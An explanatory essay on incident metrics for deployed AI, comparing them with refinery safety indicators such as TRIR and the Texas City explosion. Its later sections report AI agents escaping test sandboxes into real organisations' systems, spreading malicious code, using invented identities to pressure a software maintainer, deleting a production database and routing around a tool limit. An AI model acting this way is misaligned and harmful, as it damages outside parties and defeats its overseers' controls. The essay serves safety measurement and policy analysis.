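# Choosing incident metrics for deployed AI systems: lessons from industrial safety indicators

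## What incident metrics are and what they are used for

An incident metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, a system does harm in real use. Industries that use dangerous machinery and materials have tracked such numbers for decades. Construction firms count injuries per hour worked, airlines count deaths per passenger mile, and refineries record leaks and fires. AI developers and the governments that oversee them must now choose metrics for chatbots and for AI agents, which use tools such as email, a browser or a code repository to carry out tasks in several steps.

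Incident metrics count incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have. Definitions differ on whether to include events that only could have caused harm, and some laws cover only harm that has happened. Even the clear cases have little in common, though a yearly total would count each as one incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent examples a scam that took $25.6 million and an AI tool that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

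### Counts, rates and weights

Suppose a bank uses two AI agents to handle customers' payments. In one month, Agent A has 6 incidents in 200,000 runs and Agent B has 4 in 50,000, where a run is one task from start to finish. The number of runs is what safety specialists call exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate, which is 3 per 100,000 runs for A and 8 per 100,000 for B. A therefore looks safer by incident rate, even though it had more incidents.

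Someone at the bank then reads the case files and finds that all four of B's incidents were small payments that went out twice and came back the same day. Four of A's were the same, but in the other two the agent emptied a customer's account. The bank can account for this difference with a severity weight, a number given to each incident according to how bad it was or could have been. If a duplicate payment weighs 1 and an emptied account weighs 10, A's total is 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24.

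| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 6 | 4 |
| Runs | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 3 | 8 |
| Severity-weighted incidents per 100,000 runs | 12 | 8 |

B is ahead again, but it would not be if the bank had given an emptied account a weight of 5, because A's weighted rate would then be 7. All of these figures are correct, and the ranking depends on which one the bank looks at.

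The best-known incident rate in industry is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, which American companies have used for about half a century:

TRIR = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A firm with 2 recordable cases in 400,000 hours of work has a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 2 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1.0. The 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so a TRIR of 1.0 means roughly one recordable case a year for every 100 full-time workers. A work-related injury or illness is recordable if it leads to loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job.

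Because employers across the United States use the same definition and the same base, they can compare their rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the example of an imaginary construction machinery maker with 7 cases in 400,000 hours, a rate of 3.5. The average for firms of its size in that industry is 6.5, and a quarter of them have rates of 1.9 or lower, so the firm is better than average but outside the best quarter. AI has no agreed equivalent of either the standard definition or the hours.

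TRIR has many critics. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, describe how companies use it to choose contractors, judge managers and report to the board, although most of these comparisons are based on too few injuries to be meaningful. They also repeat an older complaint that a cut finger needing four stitches adds as much to TRIR as a death, while an event that nearly kills someone but injures no one adds nothing.

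### Near misses, lagging indicators and leading indicators

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a bank employee who steps in when a person is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Industries use different terms for such events, which can mislead anyone who compares their statistics. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out, but an "accident" if it burns a crew member. An aviation "incident" is therefore close to what other fields call a near miss.

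A lagging indicator, such as TRIR, measures harm or failure that has already happened. A leading indicator is meant to show rising risk before harm happens. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, illustrates both with a car assembly line where trips and falls hurt 22 workers in a year, mostly because hoses and tools lay on the floor. The number of falls is the lagging indicator, and how often staff inspect and clear the floor is the leading one. For a chatbot, the lagging indicator might be the number of users who came to harm, and one candidate for the leading indicator is the time the developer's staff take to review a flagged conversation.

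A candidate of that sort has to be checked to see whether it tracks risk. In one of OSHA's scenarios, the staff meet their target of clearing the floor every day, but people keep falling. Only the lagging indicator, falls, shows that there is a problem. The staff clean in the afternoon, and the floor is cluttered again by the time work starts the next morning.

### Why measurement has to continue after release

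Developers test AI systems before release by putting thousands of prepared questions to them and paying people to attack them (red-teaming). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that such tests look for failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions. After release, people use the systems in ways nobody planned for, and attackers have more time and more ideas than the testers had.

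Even if testers guessed perfectly, they could miss rare failures because tests cover far fewer conversations than the deployed product handles. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a product that handles 50 million conversations a day will produce it about 50 times daily. Bigger tests help, but few developers could run one as large as a day of their own traffic.

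The system can also change after it has been tested. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing antisemitic and violent messages on the social network X, some of them praising Hitler. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, this happened shortly after an update that relaxed the chatbot's safety filters. Any tests xAI had run on earlier versions did not cover the updated version that people were using.

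### Who holds the data

Developers see the most of what happens during a conversation, but they mostly cannot see what happens afterwards. They keep logs, and many run automated classifiers in layers, with a quick filter during the conversation, a slower model that rechecks whatever the filter flagged, and periodic reviews of the accumulated records. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own setting, can see some of the later consequences. For example, a law firm that uses a chatbot to draft a court filing learns about an invented citation when the judge complains, and the chatbot's developer may never hear of it. Users and the people around them know about harm that happens at home. Regulators know what companies must tell them. California's SB 53, for instance, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident".

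Automated detection misses a sizeable share of incidents even where the developer or operator has full access. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents at generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the cases. The figure does not apply directly to harm to users, because production incidents are an engineering category. Such harm is probably harder for software to detect, though, because much of it leaves no trace in the logs.

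Other industries deal with scattered knowledge by collecting reports from many sources. Wei and Heim quote an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one central channel, and the rest come through at least ten others. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

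Two public collections partly fill this gap. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, and its human editors group all reports about one event under a single number. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, for example, share one entry, which had 18 reports attached in 2020. By September 2026 the numbering on the database's front page had reached 1697. No law required companies to report to it, so its founders built it from events that had received press or research coverage. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, readers should therefore treat the contents as "public incidents", a sample of what became known rather than of what occurred.

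Many of the earliest entries in the AI Incident Database came from a research assistant who read the top three pages of Google results for a list of keywords.

The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and stories unrelated to either. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

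The OECD monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the monitor averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026. Both counts are rising steeply. The cause could be more harm per use, more use, or more journalists covering the subject, and neither collection records the exposure that could separate these explanations. Developers know how many conversations took place, but they miss much of the harm.

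### Four uses, and why one number rarely serves them all

People want incident metrics so they can learn from events, get warning of rising risk, compare organisations or models, and decide whether to release or restrict a system.

Learning from incidents depends on detail. McGregor imagines a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the database and finds that police arrested a man after his post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The officer can act on this one case, for instance by labelling translated text as machine-made, without knowing how often such errors occur. More reports are better for this purpose, including reports of near misses, and a rising count may simply mean that staff have become more willing to report problems.

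Ranking companies by that same count makes the one with the most candid staff look worst. Penalties add to the problem. In their review of incident reporting in nine American industries, Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer reports. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for each purpose.

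Metrics used for warning must be updated quickly, and public databases are too slow. In September 2026, the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included a Kansas police lieutenant's use of a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife, which local television had covered in October 2022. A developer's own hourly count of flagged conversations would work far better for warning. The count includes false alarms, but a sudden jump is still worth investigating. It is nearly useless for comparing two developers, because each sets its filters differently and the stricter one will flag more.

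A fair comparison needs the same definition of an incident, a similar chance of detecting one, and a common measure of exposure. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting the database's counts as comparative safety rates unless they also give a defensible exposure figure and explain the bias in coverage. A company may have many entries because it sells many products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends that firms compare themselves with employers of similar size doing similar work. By that standard, a general chatbot should not be ranked against a tool that writes up medical appointments.

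Decisions about release are even harder, because they concern a system with little or no record. The incident rate of last year's model may not apply to the new one, since a product can change a great deal while keeping the same name. The decision may also depend on a kind of harm that has never occurred, while an ordinary incident rate consists mostly of frequent, minor events. A low rate of minor harm is good in itself, but it can coexist with a serious risk of disaster, as it did at the Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

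## How low injury rates concealed the risk of explosions

The Texas City refinery, near Houston, was the third-largest in the United States. The oil company BP had run it since merging with the previous owner, Amoco, in 1999. On 23 March 2005, after a maintenance break, workers restarted a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a pipe, opened the relief valves and shot out of a tall stack into the open air. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all of them contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180 others.

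The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the result of a two-year federal investigation, attributes the accident to years of budget cuts, worn-out equipment, poor training and the way BP measured safety. The site had a very low injury rate, and BP's managers took it as evidence that the whole plant was safe.

Safety specialists distinguish between personal safety and process safety, which the managers conflated. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from everyday injuries such as slips, falls and cuts. Process safety means preventing major releases, fires and explosions in plants that handle hazardous materials. A harness that protects a worker on a ladder doesn't prevent a release from a corroded pipe.

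### What the managers saw

BP calculated its injury rate in much the same way as TRIR, and counted a death as one case. In March 2004, a ruptured pipe at its Texas City refinery caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. When the head of BP's refining and marketing business visited in July, the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate. In September, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

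One of BP's vice-presidents for health and safety said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004.

OSHA, the government's workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found that, as a result, OSHA had given less attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at the refinery, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history.

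### The warnings outside the injury rate

BP had plenty of other evidence. In 2002 a new director, who thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline", ordered a study of the site. The team rated the site's personal safety as excellent, but they also counted more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons (oil and gas products) in 2000 and 2001 and warned of a possible major accident.

After the explosion, BP appointed an outside panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. It obtained the best single series of figures, the refinery's yearly number of "loss of containment" incidents, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels that should hold it. An explosion like the one at Texas City has to start with such an escape, although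 very few escapes lead to an explosion.

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of containment incidents at Texas City | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| What BP's staff reported about personal safety there | "excellent" (internal study) | strong (internal audit) | "best ever" injury rate (site managers) |

Escapes rose by 52% in two years, while injury rates stayed low. Better recording could explain some of the rise, but there was other evidence of poor process safety. In August 2004, the site's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of the money BP's refineries had lost to process accidents that year.

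The unit that later exploded had also shown warning signs. Flammable material had escaped from its stack eight times before, and BP's staff had investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range. None of this affected the injury rate, because a release that does not ignite may injure nobody.

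Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about disasters. The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. It also listed a fear of reporting incidents among the site's main risks, so the recorded injury rate may have been lower than the true one.

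### What the investigators concluded

The Baker panel examined all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. It concluded that BP had emphasised and improved personal safety, but had mistaken that improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable. At the five refineries, injury rates did not predict process safety performance. The Chemical Safety Board reached the same conclusion about Texas City, and added that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety while process safety got worse.

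BP had learned this lesson before, after three serious process accidents in 2000 at Grangemouth, its refinery and chemical complex in Scotland. The company told the British safety regulator afterwards that a measure such as days away from work could give "a false sense of security". In 2004 three BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article recommending separate indicators for major hazards.

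BP did collect some of the right figures. In 2003 its safety staff told a committee of the board that they would track loss of containment and overdue equipment inspections, but their report the following year included neither. Texas City's process safety group also kept its own measures, but they did not count towards managers' performance contracts. A separate report to BP's chief executive for 2004 described progress on safety across the refining business but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

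The Baker panel suspected that other companies were making the same mistake. The law required American employers to record injuries, but the industry had no agreed measure of process accidents. Injury rates were therefore the figures every company already had and could compare with its rivals'.

### Longford, Deepwater Horizon and Anacortes

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers. A steel vessel had become so cold that it turned brittle, and it cracked when operators sent warm oil back through it. Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) describes the plant's record on lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) as "impeccable". Esso should have treated an earlier incident of unusual cold at the plant as a warning, but did not.

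BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon rig to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and from the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. That day the crew tested whether the well was properly sealed, got abnormal pressure readings and explained them away. The well blew out the same evening, and the explosion killed 11 people.

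Less than three weeks earlier, a fire and explosion had killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Using Performance Indicators to Drive Improvement* (2012), the refiners' trade association had been planning to give the refinery a safety award a few weeks later.

### The argument and the evidence for it

The case against using injury rates to judge the risk of explosions has two premises and a conclusion:

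1. Everyday injuries and explosions mostly have different causes.
2. Injuries are far more frequent than explosions.
3. A figure that combines the two therefore follows injuries, and it can improve while the risk of an explosion grows.

The immediate causes of falls and explosions clearly differ. A fall usually involves one person and a nearby hazard, and the protections are few and simple. An explosion usually requires several failures at once, in equipment, alarms, procedures and supervision. Hopkins points out that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's flights by the injury rate of its staff.

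However, the Baker panel also believed that most accidents of both kinds result from weaknesses in the systems a company uses to prevent them. A company that neglects training, for example, might have more falls and more fires. The injury rate can still mislead, because a company can repair one system and neglect another. In 2004 Texas City trained nearly all its employees in a programme for observing one another's behaviour, and they filed 48,000 observations that year, but the programme did not usually cover process safety. The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise: the two risks can change independently, even if their causes overlap.

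Serious process accidents are rarer than recordable injuries. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) reports a statistician's estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers will have one or two releases or other process accidents a year in the industry's most serious category. At a TRIR of 1.0, the same workforce would have 20 recordable injuries a year. Disasters on the scale of Texas City are much rarer than either.

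A hypothetical plant has 2,000 workers, 20 recordable injuries a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people and injure 180. The company runs a campaign against falls, which reduces ordinary injuries to 15 a year, but it also cuts maintenance, which raises the annual chance of an explosion to 1 in 100. TRIR will then be 0.75 instead of 1.0 in any year without an explosion, which is 99 years out of 100 on average.

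The figure would be misleading even over a period long enough to include the occasional explosion. Averaged over many years, explosions add about 0.2 cases a year before the change (195 ÷ 1,000) and about 2 after it (195 ÷ 100). The total falls from 20.2 to 17, so the plant still appears safer, although the expected number of deaths from explosions has risen tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year. More data cannot correct this, because each death is counted as a single case.

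The real figures fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. Across BP's refining and marketing business, the recordable injury rate improved by 12% between 2002 and 2003, while escapes at Texas City rose by 24%. This compares one refinery with a much larger business over a single year. The four disasters are weak evidence for a different reason. People know about these sites' injury records because the sites exploded, and plenty of other plants presumably had low injury rates and no disaster. To find out whether a low injury rate goes with a lower risk, someone would have to compare how often major accidents happened at a large number of plants with good and bad injury records, including plants that had no major accident.

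These cases show that a plant can have an excellent injury rate and still be in serious danger, so the rate cannot be used as proof of process safety. The cases do not establish whether plants with fewer injuries are, on average, somewhat less likely to explode.

### Why injury rates are still worth tracking

BP still needed to pay attention to injuries. Hopkins notes that personal safety hazards cause most workplace injuries and deaths. A company that neglected falls to concentrate on explosions could easily end up with more deaths. One of the three workers who died at Texas City in 2004 was killed in a fall, the kind of accident a good personal safety programme is meant to prevent.

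The Chemical Safety Board likewise called injury measures important for tracking frequent accidents with limited consequences. Injuries are common enough at a large site for managers to see whether a campaign against them is working, while a count of explosions will stay at zero for years whatever managers do. The mistake at Texas City was using the injury rate as a substitute for a measure of process safety, when both were needed. Hopkins adds that the process safety measure can also be a count of past failures, as long as they are failures of the process.

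### Frequent limited harms and rare severe events in AI

Harms from AI systems can be divided in a similar way. Some are frequent but affect only one person or a few per incident, such as when a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a tax return. Others are rare and severe, such as when an AI agent breaks into outside computer systems and shuts down a hospital network, or a chatbot gives a terrorist the missing step in making a biological weapon.

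"Limited" here describes how far one incident reaches, not how serious it is. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide belongs in the first group, just as a fatal fall counts as a personal safety incident. AI systems can also cause many limited harms at once, which is rare in refineries. For example, a faulty update can make a chatbot give the same wrong medical advice to thousands of people in one afternoon. Each conversation looks like a limited harm, but together they may do as much damage as a severe event. A developer that counts only conversations could miss this, so it should also look for incidents with a common cause.

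Suppose a developer publishes one figure, the number of harmful incidents per million conversations. Last year it recorded 1,000 cases of bad advice and no break-ins. This year a better model halves the bad advice, and the published rate falls by nearly half. Encouraged, the developer lets its agents work longer without supervision and gives them more passwords. These changes raise the risk of a break-in, even though the published rate has improved.

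Relying on an AI incident figure would repeat the refinery mistake only if three conditions held. First, the figure would have to consist mainly of frequent harms, which is almost certain for any count that includes every incident. Second, the risk of rare, severe harms could change independently of the risk of frequent ones. Third, decision-makers would have to treat the figure as if it covered both risks.

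The most uncertain of these is whether the two risks can change independently. Their safeguards are different. Developers reduce bad advice by training the model on better answers and filtering its output. They prevent break-ins by restricting what an agent can access, isolating the computer it runs on and checking its actions. A company could improve the first set while neglecting the second, as BP did when it reduced falls but neglected its pipes. But the same model gives the advice and runs the agent, so one change in training can affect both risks, whereas ladders and pipes have no such connection. If careless advice and dangerous actions turned out to have a common source in the model, a falling rate of bad advice would be better evidence about break-ins than a falling injury rate is about explosions.

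Texas City shows that decision-makers can misread a low injury rate even when their company knows its limits. BP had put the right lesson in writing after Grangemouth, and its staff were counting leaks from the pipes. But executives judged the site by its injury rate, and the leak count had no comparable place in their reports or contracts. An AI company could make the same mistake if its security team recorded every time an agent tried a password it should not use, but the company decided how much freedom to give its agents by looking at complaints about bad advice. To avoid this, the executives who approve new permissions for agents would need to see the security team's count as a separate figure before they decide.

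A regulator could make the same error if it chose which companies to inspect by the number of complaints from the public. It would spend most of its time on popular chatbots. It might never visit a small firm whose agents run unattended inside other companies' networks, because few members of the public would use the firm's product or have reason to complain.

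## Deciding which AI events count as incidents

BP counted 607 escapes of material at its Texas City refinery in 2004, but nobody could tell whether other companies' refineries were doing better, because the companies had no common rule for which escapes to count. The Baker panel and the Chemical Safety Board both recommended that the industry agree on one. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil companies' trade body, set out such a rule in its Recommended Practice 754. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering organisation, publishes matching guidance.

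Under the system described in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), companies sort events into four tiers. Tier 1 holds the worst accidents and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers near misses and other occasions that put a plant's safety equipment to the test, and Tier 4 covers the company's own safety work, such as audits. Each company has a good deal of choice about what to measure in Tiers 3 and 4, but Tiers 1 and 2 have fixed thresholds. An event needs to meet only one of them:

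| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a worker | Death or days away from work | Any other recordable injury |
| Injury to an outsider | Death or hospital admission | None |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 to $100,000 |
| Evacuation of the neighbourhood | Any official order, even as a precaution | None |
| Escape of dangerous material | Above a set quantity within one hour | Within a lower range in one hour |

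Under the last row, companies can count events that hurt nobody. Staff estimate how much material escaped and look up the threshold, which is lower for more dangerous substances. They don't have to judge whether someone might have died if the wind had changed. This makes it much easier for different trained people to get the same result when they measure the same event, which CCPS wants. BP's figures may have risen partly because staff recorded more of the small leaks. A threshold helps with this problem too, because large releases are harder to overlook.

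Under other rules, a fall from a ladder beside a reactor is a process safety event if a chemical release caused the fall, but not merely because the reactor was nearby. The company that operates the unit where the event began must count it, even if everyone hurt was a contractor. If staff find a spill and cannot tell how long it lasted, they assume that all of it came out within an hour.

Any threshold leaves some events out. A pipe that leaks nine-tenths of the Tier 1 quantity every hour for a day releases 21.6 times the Tier 1 quantity in total, but the leak is a Tier 2 event because it never reaches the threshold within a single hour. An overfilled tower that releases nothing counts in neither tier, although the Texas City explosion began with overfilling. The rules also exclude research laboratories, most transport and permitted routine emissions.

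Thresholds can also change. In 2021 API and CCPS moved leaks of corrosive chemicals down a tier, after deciding that they had tended to do less damage than leaks of toxic or flammable ones. Outdoor releases of strong acids went from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and those of moderate acids dropped out of Tier 2. CCPS warns that the number of reported events may fall as a result, even if the amount of acid released does not. To compare 2020 with 2022, a company would have to recount one year using the other year's thresholds.

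### Whether harm must have occurred

AI has no physical quantity that would let people avoid arguing about harm. The main definitions of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues compared in July 2026, disagree over whether it must have happened at all:

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | No, a near miss is enough |
| OECD, "incident" | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, and most kinds of harm must be serious |
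| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Yes in three of its four parts |
| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | The same as California |

The AI Incident Database has the widest definition, "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". It suits a collection that people search for lessons, but it is less suitable for counting because it doesn't specify how close to harm an event must come. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine has nearly harmed a user who was about to take that dose, but perhaps not a pharmacist who was checking the chatbot.

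The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task at a company that makes rental-management software. The company lost data and was offline for 30 hours.

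Anyone who wanted to count near misses using the hazards in the OECD's monitor would first have to remove entries that only forecast harm. A near miss has to have happened, while a hazard needs only a plausible risk of harm. For example, OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers research in which a security company warned that businesses were adopting agents faster than they could control them, but no agent in the story had done anything wrong.

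The laws are narrower because reporting creates work and possible liability for the company. The EU AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

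California's definition covers four kinds of event. The first is access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

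New York first tied its definition to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, but the final RAISE Act adopted California's text. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition, and that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report in those two states, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

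### The cases disclosed in summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that several AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems or tried to tamper with them, in some cases months earlier. All of these events happened during testing, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but the systems the agents reached belonged to people who had no part in the tests.

The first case to become public involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. While trying to solve a hacking exercise, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

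The news prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

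A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests. A Claude model took 15 of them and an OpenAI model took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly developed software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and IST reports that the institute found no evidence of harm. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

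All three cases fit the AI Incident Database's definition, the British one as a near miss. Under the OECD's definition, the first two are probably incidents, because agents entered private systems and, in one of Anthropic's cases, deleted records. The British case would be a hazard.

Under the EU's definition, it is unclear whether even the best-documented case, the Hugging Face intrusion, counts as an incident. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it, since nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was arguably no serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

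The state laws probably cover none of these events. Fischer and Presta found that, as of the end of November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. The events caused no deaths or injuries and no catastrophic harm, so only the part about deception could apply. The British case involved a lot of deception, but the agent deceived an outside volunteer, and the law requires deception of the developer. The Hugging Face case comes closest because the agents got around their developer's controls. A prosecutor would still have to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

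A regulator that counted only the reports required by these laws could therefore have recorded zero for the whole summer. The PocketOS deletion would probably be missing too, although it happened to a paying customer and did more obvious damage than some of the intrusions. The laws' threshold may be sensible for compulsory reports, but it produces a poor statistic, as counting only deaths would at a refinery.

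In October the White House also required AI companies to disclose security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The requirement followed Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The administration's statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). "Security incident" is much vaguer than the state definitions, so two companies could both comply in good faith and report very different numbers.

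### Events in testing

A measure of deployed systems might reasonably exclude events that occur during tests, since no customer is using the models. Under the American Petroleum Institute's standard, companies leave out research laboratories but count pilot plants, which are small trial versions of a full process. An AI test resembles a laboratory as long as nothing gets out of it. Once an agent has entered someone else's network, the fact that it was supposed to be in a test doesn't help the network's owner.

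These events should be counted but labeled as having arisen in testing, because readers could otherwise draw false conclusions about the product. Anthropic tested the safeguards on its released models against the three intrusions in its July report and found that one set of filters would have blocked all three, while another would have blocked two. The intrusions are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents break into other companies' systems, but better evidence of what the models may do if those filters fail.

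### A possible threshold for agents

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to material escaping from a pipe is an action that crosses from the system's own workspace into someone else's property or records without permission. A developer could count every such action, whether or not it did damage. Like a leak, the action leaves evidence that two people can check, so counting it doesn't require guessing what might have followed.

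The permission has to come from the owner of the outside system. The agent's instructions are a poor test because they may be incomplete. In Anthropic's exercises, none of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Checking whether the agent broke through a barrier is also not enough. The State Department's visa form was open to the public, and the British testers had chosen to put their agents online, but in both cases the agents did things to outsiders without their agreement.

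A rule this broad would also count trivial events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used public link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of its own tools. Creating a short link is an action on another company's website, but few people would consider it as serious as a break-in. Developers would need a threshold like the one between Tier 1 and Tier 2, perhaps based on whether the agent obtained private data, changed records or interrupted a service. They would also have to publish the threshold and recount earlier years whenever they changed it.

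The idea works much less well for chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, it crosses no boundary that a log could show, because the user asked for advice and the chatbot replied. The measurable quantities are money lost, days in hospital or deaths, which are all harms that have already happened. A developer can still count answers that break a written rule, for example by recommending a dose above the safe maximum, but needs a separate rule for each kind of advice. For many conversations, such as those in which a chatbot encourages a delusion, reviewers will have to use judgement and will sometimes disagree.

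### One flaw, three intrusions or six runs

People who agree that an event counts as an incident can still reasonably disagree about how many incidents there were. Anthropic counted the six runs as three incidents, grouping four that had attacked the same company and counting the other two separately. Someone measuring how often tests go wrong would count six. An engineer might count one, because the same misconfiguration had left all six runs online.

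Counting the victims raises the same difficulty. One of the models published malicious software, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The model then used what it had collected from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Anthropic counted that company as the affected organisation. The other 14 systems had also run the hostile code, so their owners could reasonably be counted too.

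The figures changed again in September, when Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some test runs with internet access. It found a fourth incident among them, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure, but by September it also blamed two faults in the models' behaviour: they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued their task recklessly. Counting the misconfiguration, which was still the common factor, there were at least three flaws.

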